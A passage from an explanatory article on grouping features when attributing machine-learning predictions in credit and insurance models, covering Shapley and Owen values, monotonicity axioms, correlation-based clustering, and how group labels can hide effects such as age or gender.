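This case may test the individual axiom rather than the pairwise one. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers replaced late-payment counts above four with four. If they did so for this applicant, the model's input changed from 2, 2, 4 to 2, 3, 4, which adds a late payment instead of making one older. The lower totals would still be wrong, but they would violate the individual axiom.

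The axioms also assume that the model is monotone, but an ordinary neural network may not be. Chen trained a neural network without constraints on the same dataset. For one borrower, an additional payment 30 to 59 days late lowered the predicted risk by 1.5 percentage points, yet the baseline Shapley credit for the number of such payments rose, so the explanation hid a fault in the model. A lender should check that its model is monotone before relying on this argument.

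### Log odds and the size of the problem

Both invented models are linear until σ turns their output into a probability. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, prefer to explain the log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because lenders usually fit their models on that scale. Their method, developed at the bank Wells Fargo, uses baseline Shapley values to divide the difference in log odds between a declined applicant and an acceptable reference among the input features.

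Neither example shows a reversal on the log-odds scale. With any of the three methods, the late-payment features contribute 40 and then 60 in the first example, and 45 and then 60 in the second.

The same is probably true of the Give Me Some Credit case. Chen writes a model of this type as a transformed sum, with one function for the three late-payment counts and separate functions for the other features. If the later model has the same form, the payment-history group's contribution is simply added to those of the other features before the transformation, so all three methods would give the group the same total on that scale. The reversal would then come from explaining the probability instead of the untransformed sum.

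A lender that explains log odds can therefore avoid these particular reversals without grouping, unless the log odds themselves contain interactions among three or more features. Such interactions can easily occur in a model built from decision trees.

For lenders that explain probabilities, the slope formula limits when summed Shapley credit can fall. Suppose the log odds are a sum of one term for each of three features, and both late-payment terms raise the risk. Each slope in the formula is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability of default for that slope's coalition, and this product is never more than 1/4. The formula has only one negative term, and the slope at the applicant's own prediction has four times its weight. The summed credit can therefore fall only if *p*(1 − *p*) is below 1/16 at the applicant's own prediction, which here requires a predicted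 probability of default above about 93%.

Perhaps few declined applicants are that risky. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) simulates applicants of whom 8.7% default, and a lender that declines the riskiest fifth. Even if every defaulter were in that fifth, only 43.5% of the declined applicants would default.

At lower risks, the credit that integrated gradients gives a group can fall when the group raises the prediction more. Suppose the baseline log odds are −3 (a risk of about 5%), the late-payment group adds 15 and a feature outside the group subtracts 10. If the group adds 16 instead, the predicted risk rises from 88% to 95%, but the group's credit falls from 2.50 to 2.41.

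These limits apply to simple models, and real ones may reverse more often. Chen and colleagues report only one reversal in real data, for an applicant with nine late payments and a card over its limit. This case shows that reversals happen outside invented examples, but not how many applicants they affect.

### Why the axioms cannot choose the group

Chen and colleagues advise grouping features whenever a change in one should change the attribution of the whole group. They say this usually happens when several features describe the same characteristic, such as delinquency, credit inquiries or trade frequency. They would not expect it with late payments and yearly income, because another late payment need not raise the combined attribution of the two.

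But the group Shapley value of late payments and income cannot fall either. The proof requires only that the group contain the monotone feature, so the result holds whatever the other members are. In the first example, an analyst could group the number of late payments with the external credit score and leave out the amount overdue. This senseless group's credit would rise from 0 to 0.5 when the applicant goes from two late payments to four, while the sensible group's credit would hardly change.

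Every possible grouping satisfies the axiom in the same way, including one with each feature on its own and one with all features together. The axiom therefore helps to choose a calculation once the groups are fixed. If a lender wants to report a total for payment history, the axiom is a reason to compute it with the group Shapley value instead of adding up the credits of individual features, but it does not show that payment history should be a group.

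Work on the Owen value has the same limitation. Naudot and colleagues supply the login group in their fraud example before calculating anything. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* notes that the value's effectiveness "critically depends on how feature groups are defined", and adds a separate criterion for choosing regions of an image.

Chen and colleagues' pairwise axiom requires features with strong pairwise monotonicity to be in the same group, which is too broad if taken literally. In the model they use for their invariance argument, σ(*x*<sub>1</sub> + 2*x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub> − 10), one more long delay always raises the risk more than one more unit of *x*<sub>3</sub>. The axiom would therefore put *x*<sub>3</sub> in the payment-history group, although the example depends on keeping it out. Similarly, if a 90-day delay always raised the risk more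 than an additional dependant, the axiom would group late payments with family size.

The motivation for the axiom is a better guide to grouping than the inequality. In Give Me Some Credit, the two columns for shorter delays count payments that were late by that much "but no worse", so a debt moves from one column to the next as it gets older. This one event changes both columns, and a lender would want to describe it as one change in payment history. No comparable event moves a count from the dependants column to a late-payment column. But this reason for grouping the late-payment columns comes from knowing how they record events, not from the model's response.

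### When the reference changes too

The proof assumes a fixed baseline. It also works for a marginal value function, which averages over many baselines that do not depend on the applicant's values. It fails for a conditional value function, because changing the payment history also changes which values of the unknown features are likely.

Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample with the model *f* = 100*x* + *y*, where the data contain the (*x*, *y*) pairs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often. For an input with *x* = 1, raising *y* from 0 to 1 raises the prediction from 100 to 101 but lowers the conditional Shapley credit of *y* from 16.1 to −7.9. The credit falls because *x* is always 1 when *y* is 0 but only half the time when *y* is 1, so learning that *y* is 1 lowers the expected prediction.

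Grouping does not fix this. Suppose *y* is grouped with a feature *z*, which is independent of *x* and *y* and adds its own value to the prediction. The group's credit is then *y*'s credit plus the difference between *z* and its average. If *z* stays the same, the group's credit still falls by 24 points.

A lender's approval decisions can create such a pattern. If the lender used to accept people with late payments only when their card use was low, late payments among its customers would be a sign of low card use. Sudjianto and Burakov discuss this problem for lenders that observe repayment only on accounts they approved. Approval policy affects which values of a missing characteristic occur with the known ones, even if it does not change the risk of an applicant whose characteristics are all known.

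The axiom makes sense only for credit that is meant to be true to the model. For such credit the fall is misleading, and Sundararajan and Najmi warn that a reader might conclude that the model is not monotone. The fall may be correct if the credit is meant to be true to the data instead.

The lender can also change the baseline by picking a new reference for each applicant. Nair and colleagues allow this, for example by comparing a declined applicant with the nearest point that the model would accept. Sudjianto and Burakov divide the gap between a declined applicant and 50 accepted ones who scored close to the cutoff. In their simulation, choosing the accepted applicants most similar to the declined one, instead of a random sample, changed the leading group of features for 32% of declined applicants.

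One of the largest changes was for an applicant who had an account at least 90 days late and was using 53% of the card limit. When the applicant was compared with a random sample, delinquency contributed 1.87 units of log odds and card borrowing contributed −0.07. When the comparison was with the similar applicants, all of whom had been late at least once, delinquency contributed only 0.61 and card borrowing contributed the most, at 1.14.

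A worse payment history could therefore receive a smaller attribution if it changes which applicants are used for comparison. Suppose each late payment adds 5 points in an additive model, and an applicant with two late payments is compared with people who have none. Payment history gets 10 points. If a third late payment makes the lender switch to comparing the applicant with people who have two, payment history gets only 5 points, however the features are grouped.

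Chen questioned demand monotonicity a year before the group version appeared. Chen argues that in a model that caps the total risk from late payments, the credit given to longer delays may reasonably fall once the cap applies. The example changes both counts at once, while the axiom holds one fixed, so it is not quite a counterexample. But it raises a fair question about whether credit measured from a distant baseline should track every small change in a record.

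Chen suggests using the applicant's earlier record as the baseline when the purpose is to explain a change. With (2, 2, 2) as the baseline and (4, 2, 2) as the new record, only the number of late payments differs, so it gets the whole increase in risk under every method discussed here. When debts grow older, the two late-payment counts together get the whole increase, even if an analyst simply adds their credits. Using this baseline therefore avoids both reversals without the group Shapley value. However, it explains only why the risk has risen since the earlier record, not why the lender declined the application.

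### Other monotonicity axioms favour other methods

The choice of monotonicity axiom largely determines which attribution method satisfies the axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that, under minor technical conditions, baseline Shapley values are the only method that satisfies demand monotonicity, linearity, the dummy rule, symmetry and invariance to the units of single features. If proportionality replaces demand monotonicity, integrated gradients are the only method that satisfies the axioms. Proportionality requires credits to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero.

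*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also derives integrated gradients using a monotonicity axiom, which compares credit per unit of change, including between different features. Integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies this axiom together with completeness, the dummy rule and linearity. However, *Explaining Risks* (2025) finds that a similar axiom for attributions of financial risk conflicts with the dummy rule and completeness.

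Chen's earlier paper preferred integrated gradients for late payments for a related reason. The paper requires that a longer delay receive at least as much credit per payment as a shorter one. Take the model log(1 + 10*x*<sub>1</sub> + 9*x*<sub>2</sub>), with four long delays (*x*<sub>1</sub>) and one short one (*x*<sub>2</sub>). Baseline Shapley gives the long delays about 2.7 in total and the short one about 1.3. Each long delay therefore gets 0.67, about half the credit of the short one, although the model gives long delays more weight. Integrated gradients give the long delays 3.2 in total, or 0.80 each, and the short one 0.72.

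The Owen value, recommended later, does not solve this problem. If the two counts form the only group in that model, their Owen values equal their baseline Shapley values. A lender could report a sound total for payment history and still suggest, in the breakdown, that a short delay counts for more than a long one.

*Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026), a more recent paper by the same lead author, returns to single features. It applies monotonicity axioms to words and phrases in financial text and proves that baseline Shapley values satisfy several of them. One of its examples still shows why joint credit can be useful. When a company reports "stable" instead of "strong" earnings, a language model's sentiment score falls from 0.94 to 0.87. The adjective's credit falls much more, from 0.95 to 0.57, while the credit of "earnings" rises from 0.05 to 0.34. The two words' combined credit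 falls from 1.00 to 0.91, which is much closer to the change in the score.

Sudjianto and Burakov group delinquency features without using a monotonicity axiom. In real data on home-equity credit lines, they put five delinquency fields in one block and replace them all together. They justify blocks by saying that some fields need to be interpreted together. They give a more specific reason for grouping card balance, limit and utilization. Utilization is the balance divided by the limit, so changing one field alone would describe an impossible applicant.

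## Groups found from statistical dependence

The reasons for grouping so far require knowing what the columns mean. A lender with hundreds of engineered columns may not have that written down, and two analysts may group the same columns differently. Clustering needs only the data, because it groups columns whose values depend on each other.

### From correlations to a tree

The analyst usually starts by measuring how strongly the two features in each pair depend on each other. The analyst then turns this measure into a distance, merges the closest features step by step into a tree, and cuts the tree at a chosen height. Features that merged with each other below the cut form a group.

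Suppose a lender calculates the distance between two features as one minus the absolute value of their correlation, and gets these distances for three late-payment counts and card use.

| Distance | 60–89 days late | 90+ days late | Card use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–59 days late | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 60–89 days late | | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 90+ days late | | | 0.90 |

The two counts of shorter delays are closest, so they merge first, at a height of 0.40. The next merge depends on how the analyst measures the distance between groups, a choice called the linkage. With one feature taken from each group, single linkage uses the distance between the closest pair, complete linkage uses the distance between the most distant pair, and average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs.

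| Linkage | 90-day count joins at | Card use joins at |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Complete | 0.90 | 0.75 |

With a cut at 0.70, single and average linkage produce a payment-history group and leave card use by itself. Complete linkage also leaves the 90-day count by itself. With a cut at 0.80, complete linkage groups card use with the shorter delays but still leaves out the 90-day count, because it is 0.90 away from card use. Single and average linkage put all four features in one group at this cut.

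### Twelve groups of bank-account features

Aas and colleagues proposed clustering as a way to make long lists of Shapley values easier to use. They measure dependence with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of customers. A pair counts as +1 if the customer with the higher value of feature *j* also has the higher value of feature *k*, and as −1 if the order is reversed. If *n*<sub>+</sub> pairs have the same order in both features and *n*<sub>−</sub> pairs have opposite orders, the average over all pairs of *n* customers is

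$$\tau_{jk}=\frac{n_+-n_-}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

The distance is 1 − |τ|, so features that move in opposite directions also count as close. The researchers use complete linkage.

They applied this to a model of mortgage default with 28 features, all summarising a year of daily bank records. The records cover the balances of credit, checking and savings accounts, the sum of those balances, the number of transactions and the money paid in. For each series, the features include summaries such as the average, the maximum and the standard deviation. Clustering reduced the 28 features to twelve groups. One group contains the average, the maximum and the standard deviation of the number of transactions. Another contains only the standard deviation of the checking balance relative to its average.

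A group's credit is the sum of its features' Shapley values. Aas and colleagues point out that correlated features can therefore rank among the ten most important as a group, even if none of them does individually.

The number twelve depended partly on the researchers' choices, because they selected the cut with a penalty function and set its tuning parameter to 0.1 instead of the software's default of 1. They describe their choices of dependence measure and clustering method as "not canonical in any sense". But they recommend clustering the features once for all customers, since a separate clustering for each would make explanations hard to compare.

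The formula for τ works poorly for rare events, because a pair of borrowers with the same value contributes zero. Suppose 5% of borrowers have had a 90-day delay, and a file records this twice, in identical yes-or-no columns. Only 9.5% of pairs of borrowers differ on it, so τ is 0.095 and the distance between the two copies is 0.905. A common variant, τ-b, corrects for ties and gives exact copies a value of 1. Ties matter much less for bank balances than for counts of late payments.

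### Dependence that correlation misses

Correlation and Kendall's τ can both be close to zero for features that depend strongly on each other, if the relationship rises in one range and falls in another. Miroshnikov and colleagues therefore use the maximal information coefficient, or MIC. To calculate it, one lays a grid over the scatter plot of two features and measures their mutual information, which is how much the row of a point reveals about its column. The coefficient is the highest value over all grids *G*, after a correction for the size of the grid:

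$$\mathrm{MIC}(X,Y)=\sup_G \frac{I\bigl((X,Y)|_G\bigr)}{\log \lVert G\rVert},$$

where ‖*G*‖ is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. The result lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 only if the two features are independent. It stays the same if an analyst replaces income with its logarithm.

The researchers tested the measure on seven simulated variables. Four formed one group: a number and noisy versions of its square, its sine and its half. Two others were the coordinates of points on a noisy circle, and the seventh was unrelated to the rest. With average linkage and a cut at 0.7, the distance 1 − MIC recovered exactly these three groups. Ordinary correlation with the same cut grouped only the number and its half.

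MIC does not solve the problem of rare events, however. A yes-or-no column that is "yes" for 5% of borrowers contains only 0.29 bits of information, so by the definition above, two exact copies of it have a MIC of 0.29 and a distance of 0.71. A cut at 0.5 would put them in different groups.

### Credit at every level of the tree

A clustering tree contains many groupings, one for each height at which an analyst could cut it. These groupings are nested, since raising the cut can merge groups but never splits them. Miroshnikov and colleagues define credits for the whole tree at once. The calculation starts at the top, where one group receives the entire difference between the prediction and the reference. It uses a chosen rule to divide this amount among the branches, then divides each branch's credit among its own branches, and so on down to single features. If the rule is efficient, the credits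 below any branching point add up to the credit above it.

In the earlier example with two late-payment counts (*A* and *B*) and card use, a tree that merges *A* and *B* first gives the Owen values already calculated, 22.5 points for late payment and 12.5 for card use.

The disadvantage is that each credit depends on the shape of the tree, even if the lender lists every feature separately. If *A* had merged with card use first, card use would get 10.25 points instead of 12.5, and the two late-payment counts together would get 24.75. A small change in the estimated distances can reverse the order of two merges and so change the credits.

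### Independent groups and stable credit

The main result of Miroshnikov and colleagues concerns models that make similar predictions but compute them differently. As the earlier example of copied columns showed, two such models can have very different marginal credits. In the researchers' extreme example, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are two measurements of the same quantity, which has a standard deviation of 1, and each measurement has an error of about 0.01. The output of the model 10(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>) then stays close to zero, with a standard deviation of only 0.14. But the marginal credits of the two features, 10*x*<sub>1</sub> and −10*x*<sub>2</sub>, each have a standard deviation of about 10.

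Grouping removes this instability if the groups are independent of each other. Let *Q* be the features of all the groups that are already known. If the remaining groups are independent of *Q*, knowing *Q* does not change which of their values are likely, so

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_Q=x_Q\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_Q,X_{\bar Q})\bigr].$$

The left side is the conditional value function and the right side is the marginal one. The two are equal for every set of whole groups, so they give the same group Shapley values. The dispute over whether credit should be true to the model or true to the data therefore does not matter at the group level.

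Credits also become stable across models. The conditional value function uses only a model's predictions for cases that can occur, so two models with the same predictions for those cases get the same conditional credits. With independent groups, this also holds for marginal credits. If two models differ slightly, the root-mean-square difference in a group's Shapley value is no larger than the root-mean-square difference in their predictions.

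The result holds for the group Shapley value and the total of a group's Owen values, even when features from different groups interact in the model. It does not always hold for the sum of a group's ordinary Shapley values. Miroshnikov and colleagues show this with a model that multiplies two independent features, one of which is grouped with an unused feature that depends on it. The sum for that group differs between the marginal and conditional versions.

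Distances between pairs of features cannot establish that groups are independent. Suppose two columns record independent coin flips, and a third records whether the flips match. Each pair of columns is independent, so clustering would keep all three apart, yet any two of them determine the third. The bank-account example is also far from the ideal case. For one customer, the twelfth group raised the predicted risk the most according to a method that allowed for dependence, but lowered it the most according to the original method, which treats features as independent. This disagreement may come from dependence between groups, the use of summed credits, or errors in estimating the credits.

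### Models that predict alike

Miroshnikov and colleagues tested the result on simulated data with three features. The first two were noisy measurements of almost the same thing, and the third was independent of them. The outcome was three times the product of the second and third features, plus a little noise, so the first feature had no direct role. They trained two models on 25,000 cases, one with XGBoost and one with GBM, which both build collections of decision trees. The XGBoost model barely used the first feature, while the GBM model relied on it heavily.

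The two models' predictions typically differed by 0.09. Their marginal Shapley values differed by 0.181 for the first feature, 0.186 for the second and 0.051 for the third. After the researchers grouped the first two features, the differences were 0.052 for the pair and 0.049 for the third feature. (The paper prints the last figure as 0.49, but describes both as about half the difference between the models.)

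In a second simulation, they trained XGBoost on five datasets with different amounts of noise in the first two features, and compared the credits with those of the true formula. In the dataset without noise, the first feature's credit was off by 0.674, because the model relied partly on each of two nearly interchangeable columns. In the noisiest dataset, the model mostly ignored the first feature, as the true formula does, and the error was 0.067. The pair's credit was off by 0.027 to 0.044 in all five datasets.

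The effect was weaker on real data. The researchers used the public dataset of credit-card clients mentioned earlier and removed sex, marital status and age, leaving 20 features. A cut at 0.49 produced twelve groups. The six monthly bill amounts formed one group, the six monthly repayment statuses formed three pairs, and each remaining feature was alone. The credit limit ranked above each individual bill amount but below the bill amounts as a group, as one would expect when the importance of one characteristic is split among several columns.

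The stability test compared the first model's credits at four cuts with those of a second model, trained for the test and about equally accurate (its AUC was 0.795, against 0.801 for the first). At every cut, group credits differed less between the models than single-feature credits did. With six groups, the total difference in credits was about the same as the difference in the models' predictions.

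The comparison did not include random groups of the same sizes, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from grouping dependent features. Merging any features can make opposite differences cancel. A single group of all 20 features would be perfectly stable in this sense, because its credit is the prediction minus the average prediction. An analyst therefore can't use stability to decide where to stop merging.

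### A block score for whole datasets

Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, score groups without using coalitions. Their method ranks features for a whole dataset instead of explaining one prediction. It first subtracts a central value from each feature and from the model's output, then multiplies the two for every case. The product *p<sub>ij</sub>* for case *i* and feature *j* is positive when the feature and the output are both above or both below their centres. The block score of a group *G* is

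$$\mathrm{CIR}(G)=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\sum_{j\in G}\sum_i p_{ij}}{\sum_{j\in G}\sum_i |p_{ij}|}\right).$$

A score of 1 means the features always move with the output, 0 means they always move against it, and 1/2 is neutral. The groups can come from domain knowledge or clustering.

The formula makes the block score a weighted average of its members' scores, with larger weights for features whose products are larger in magnitude. Adding exact copies of a feature to a block of such copies therefore leaves the score unchanged. But a block cannot score higher than its highest-scoring member, so the method misses characteristics whose importance comes from many small contributions.

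The average also depends on the units of the features. If two features have scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and equal weights, the group scores 0.75. Recording the second feature in cents instead of dollars multiplies its weight by 100 and lowers the group's score to about 0.60. A group made up of the "smoker" and "non-smoker" columns always scores exactly 1/2, however strongly smoking affects the output, because the two columns move in opposite directions. Clustering by the absolute value of the correlation would group these two columns together.

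Sengupta and colleagues evaluated the method mainly for speed and consistency, on 29 datasets. With 20% to 40% of the rows, it nearly reproduced the full ranking on most datasets and ran three to nine times faster. In one comparison it took 0.17 seconds, against 24.89 for SHAP, and the rankings were similar (Kendall's τ was 0.82). Average accuracy was 0.62 when predictions used only the method's eight highest-ranked features, compared with 0.73 to 0.77 for six other measures. They tested groups on simulated data with blocks of correlated genes, where the leading features mostly kept their ranks. This supports the ranking's consistency, but it doesn't show that a block's score reflects how much the model relies on that block.

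### Regions of images and stretches of time

An image has too many pixels to credit separately, and a single pixel rarely means anything. SHAP's standard method for images divides the picture into rectangles, then halves those that receive the most credit. It places the edges of the rectangles without regard to the objects in the picture.

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, build the tree from the picture itself. They start with single pixels and repeatedly merge the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

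$$(\text{colour range})^2\times\text{area}\times\sqrt{\text{perimeter}},$$

calculated for the merged region. Areas of uniform colour thus merge early, and the area term keeps the tree reasonably balanced. The explanation then works down from the whole image. It calculates Owen values for the branches and keeps splitting the region with the most credit until it has used up a fixed number of model evaluations.

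The researchers compared this tree with the grid and other methods in seven experiments, including image classification, object detection, locating facial features and finding defects in hazelnuts. They measured how quickly the model's output recovered as they restored the most important pixels, how quickly it fell as they removed them, and how well the highlighted area overlapped with a hand-drawn outline of the object. The new tree did better than the grid on average, and 100 model evaluations were enough for it to outperform most of the other methods.

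Twenty people also ranked four explanations for each of four images by how helpful they were. They ranked the new method first in 51% of cases, with an average rank of 1.79, and the grid first in 6%, with an average rank of 3.24. These rankings measure perceived helpfulness, so they do not show that people understood the model better. The overlap measure also favours groups that follow visible edges, even if the model relies on something else in the picture. One of the seven experiments avoids this problem by using an artificial model whose output depends only on the pixels inside the outline.

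For the brain scans in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, ordinary SHAP scattered credit across the brain, while grouping correlated regions concentrated it on the tumour. Doctors would find the concentrated explanation more plausible, but if the model had learned from irrelevant parts of the scan, an accurate explanation would be scattered.

*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) groups the variables in time series using another measure of nonlinear dependence. It then divides each group's history wherever its distribution changes abruptly, and treats each group in each period as one player. For example, price, trading volume and volatility during a market crisis could be one player. On artificial data with planted patterns, the method's overlap with those patterns was 24.4% higher than the strongest competitor's. On four real datasets, removing the inputs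 it ranked highest changed the models' output more than removing those chosen by five other methods.

### Where dependence and meaning disagree

Grouping by dependence and grouping by meaning often give the same answer, but they differ in two of the four possible cases.

| | Strongly correlated | Weakly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| **Same characteristic** | Payments 30–59 days late and 60–89 days late | Common mild delinquency and rare severe delinquency |
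| **Different characteristics** | Age and length of credit history | Late payments and number of dependants |

Short and severe payment delays both describe payment history, but a rare event cannot correlate strongly with a common one. Suppose that among 1,000 borrowers, 200 have had a short delay, 50 have had a severe one, and 30 have had both. Short delays are then much more common among borrowers who have had a severe delay (60%) than among the others (18%). Yet the correlation between the two columns is only 0.23, and the distance is 0.77. Even if all 50 had also had a short delay, the correlation would be only 0.46 and the distance 0.54, so a cut at 0.5 always separates columns with these frequencies.

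The applicant would then see payment history as two smaller reasons, and attribution would shift from one group to the other as a debt aged. Grouping by meaning avoids this, but the group's total doesn't show which kind of delay mattered. This omission loses more information when the features are weakly correlated, because each contains information that the other lacks.

In the card data, for example, the cut at 0.49 divided the six repayment status columns among three groups, although they all record whether the client paid on time, each in a different month.

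Clustering can also depend on how the lender records its data. Chen and colleagues consider it equally valid to record late payments cumulatively, as those over 30, over 60 and over 90 days late. In the example, 220 borrowers have had a delay, including all 50 with a severe one. The correlation between "any delay" and "severe delay" is 0.43, so the distance is 0.57 instead of 0.77. A cut at 0.6 would group the columns in the cumulative file but separate them in the original. The group Shapley value gives the same credit in both files only if the groups are the same, and here clustering would produce different groups.

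Clustering tends to merge age and length of credit history, which are strongly correlated because a 22-year-old cannot have a 20-year credit history. If the explanation gives both features a single attribution, an applicant cannot tell whether the model counted youth or a short record against them, and an auditor cannot tell whether the model used age. Miroshnikov and colleagues did not face this problem in the card data because they had removed age before clustering.

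Keeping age and credit history separate also causes problems. Marginal credits are then computed partly from impossible people, such as the 22-year-old with 20 years of credit history. Two models with nearly identical predictions may also have different credits, with most going to age in one and to credit history in the other. Each column has a clear meaning, but the size of its credit depends on details of training that the data don't determine.

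Dependence also doesn't show why features vary together. Kim and Park warn that their groups are not causal. Late payments and high card use may be correlated because one leads to the other, because losing a job causes both, or because of how the lender chose its customers. Miroshnikov and colleagues note that the heights in a tree could represent meaning, or a mixture of meaning and dependence, but they use only dependence in their experiments.

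### How the cut and the sample change the groups

In the card data, the number of groups falls quickly as the cut rises. Miroshnikov and colleagues report 15 groups at 0.46, although their numbering of the merges implies 14. There are 12 groups at 0.49, 10 at 0.62 and 6 at 0.77. Raising the cut from 0.46 to 0.49 therefore removes at least two groups. The data don't determine which cut is correct. A low cut leaves more dependence between groups, which weakens the stability result, while a high cut combines features that a reader would want to see separately.

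Sampling adds uncertainty, especially for rare events. If 36 rather than 30 of the 50 borrowers with a severe delay had also had a short one, the correlation would be 0.30 and the distance 0.70. With a cut at 0.75, that difference of six people out of 1,000 would determine whether payment history is one group or two.

A larger sample does not help if it represents the wrong population. If a lender accepted late payers only when their card use was low, late payment and card use will be negatively correlated among its customers. Because the distance ignores the sign of the correlation, clustering could group the two features even if they are unrelated among all applicants. The lender would then explain its decisions to new applicants using a group that its past decisions created.

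## How a grouping can mislead

A lender can correctly calculate how much a group of features contributed to a prediction and still mislead an applicant, because one number stands for several facts. The risk depends on which features are grouped. Three counts of late payments usually push the prediction in the same direction and call for the same response from the applicant, but the features in a broader group may not.

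### Opposite effects that cancel

Suppose a lender's model is additive and its explanations use a fixed baseline, so that summed attributions, group Shapley values and Owen totals all agree. An applicant's late payments raise the predicted risk by 12 percentage points, and a long record of borrowing lowers it by 12. High card use adds 3 points and low income adds 2. If the lender groups late payments with length of record as "credit history", their effects cancel, the group's attribution is zero, and card use becomes the leading reason. Yet the predicted risk would fall by 12 points without the late payments, and by only 3 if card use were reduced to its baseline.

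The zero is correct in that credit history as a whole did not change the prediction. But an applicant with no late payments and a record of baseline length would get the same explanation. Owen values would distinguish the two applicants by showing the first applicant's +12 and −12 within the group.

When features interact, even the Owen value can hide their effects. Suppose a fraud model adds 10 points for a new billing address or a new delivery address, but nothing when both are new, because the customer has probably moved. For a customer with two new addresses, each one adds 10 points if it becomes known first and removes 10 if it becomes known second. The group and each address all get zero, although the prediction would rise by 10 points if only one address were new.

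Late-payment counts cannot cancel each other in this way if the model is monotone and the baseline is zero, because each count can then only raise the risk. They can cancel if the baseline is an average customer, since an applicant may have more short delays than average and fewer long ones.

### Which fact mattered

A broad group can also hide what the applicant could do. Suppose two declined applicants each need to lower their predicted risk by 5 points to qualify. For the first, low income adds 9 points and existing debts add 1, and for the second these numbers are reversed. If the lender groups income with debts, which is close to what Chen and colleagues' advice on ratios would produce, both explanations show 10 points for "finances", even though paying off the debts would help only the second applicant qualify.

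The car insurance model of Jullum and colleagues shows the same problem in real data. They trained a random forest on 10,302 records to predict whether a customer had a claim, and the average predicted probability was 27%. Their "Personal Information" group lists 13 features:

- age, gender and marital status
- education, income, job category and years in the job
- home value, whether the driver lives in a city, and distance to work
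- children at home, children who drive, and single parenthood

Track record and car information list four features each. (The lists name 21 features in all, although the paper counts 23.)

One of the four drivers Jullum and colleagues discuss is a single mother of four who drives 27 miles to work. Personal information raised her predicted probability more than the other groups did. They find this unsurprising, given her travel distance and the two children who drive, but the group's credit doesn't show whether those features were responsible. Another driver, a 50-year-old woman with a PhD and no children at home, drives 42 miles to work, and personal information lowered her predicted probability. Her long commute may have raised it and been outweighed by other facts, or distance may matter little in this model, and we can't tell which from the group credits.

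A 37-year-old father had one recent claim, ten points on his driving record and a licence revoked within the last seven years. His track record raised the prediction considerably. He can learn from the explanation that his track record mattered more than his circumstances or his car, which is useful, but not whether the revoked licence or the points accounted for most of the increase.

Jullum and colleagues acknowledge that grouping may leave too little detail or "disguise single feature contributions of interest". They argue that when there are many features, the benefits of faster computation and fewer small, scattered credits far outweigh the risk of oversimplifying. Some readers also need only group-level detail. In another of their examples, a house-price model has a "locality" group containing the distances to shops, public transport and a gym. A buyer who learns that a central location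 raised the price of a flat has probably learned enough, since the buyer can't change the flat's location.

The argument is convincing for models with hundreds of inputs, but less so for the insurance example. A reader could still take in a list of 23 features, and using ten groups instead of three would have required only 512 terms per group. The only evidence that the three-group explanations are intuitive is that they look plausible for four drivers. Nobody tested whether customers understood them or could act on them.

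### Protected attributes under a harmless label

The personal information group also contains gender, age and marital status. Suppose being male raises a driver's predicted probability by 4 points, while his income lowers it by 7 and his education by 3. The group's total for him is −6. If being female lowers the prediction by 4 points, the total for a woman with the same income and education is −14. Both drivers would learn that their personal information counted in their favour, but not that gender made a difference of 8 points.

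An auditor who can run the model could find this effect by changing only gender. Someone who has only customers' group credits could not separate the effect of gender from that of the other twelve features. Jullum and colleagues propose a similar group for a model of shopping behaviour, "customer details", which would combine gender, age and occupation.

In lending, grouping age with other features under a label such as "applicant profile" would hide how much age counted. The federal notice that lenders send to declined applicants, printed in the CFPB sample forms, lists age among the prohibited grounds for discrimination, along with race, colour, religion, national origin, sex and marital status. But the law permits lenders to consider age in certain credit scoring systems, as the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* notes, so a lawful model could use it.

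Grouping can hide features that stand in for a protected attribute in the same way. According to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can serve as proxies for unfair practices. If a lender merged both records into a group called "stability", an applicant would have no reason to ask about the rent record. The lender may not intend this, but choosing the groups and labels gives it another way to hide a feature, as choosing the age ranges did in Hwang and colleagues' experiments.

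### Groups that win by size

A group with many features can rank first even if each of them matters little. If each of the 13 personal features adds 1 point and each of the four track-record features adds 2, personal information ranks first, with 13 points to track record's 8.

A group with more features tends to get a larger credit, positive or negative, even when its features don't consistently push the prediction in the same direction. Suppose the insurance model were additive and all 21 listed features were independent and equally important, with credits that follow a normal distribution around zero. The typical size of a group's credit would then grow with the square root of its number of features, so the credit for personal information would typically be about 1.8 times as large as the credit for a group of four. Personal information would get the largest credit, positive or negative,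 for 55% of drivers. If the three groups were the same size, each would get the largest credit for 33% of drivers.

Naudot and colleagues point out that a group can score high either because its members have a strong joint effect or because it contains several features that are important individually. For example, a group credit of 12 points could come from three features worth 4 points each, or from two features that add nothing alone but 12 points together. If it comes from the two features, changing either one would remove the whole effect.

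Dividing a group's credit by its number of features would not solve the problem. If late payment is worth 12 points and the lender stores it in four identical columns, the group's Shapley value is still 12, but the average per column is 3. Dividing would make late payment look less important just because it is stored in more columns, which is the distortion that grouping was supposed to remove.

A group's high total is appropriate when its features describe one characteristic, even if that characteristic fills many columns. "Personal information" is a category of data rather than a single characteristic, so its rank depends heavily on how the analyst sorted the columns. Moving the five features about work, education and income into a separate group would leave eight and could change which group ranks first.

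### Credits from different groupings

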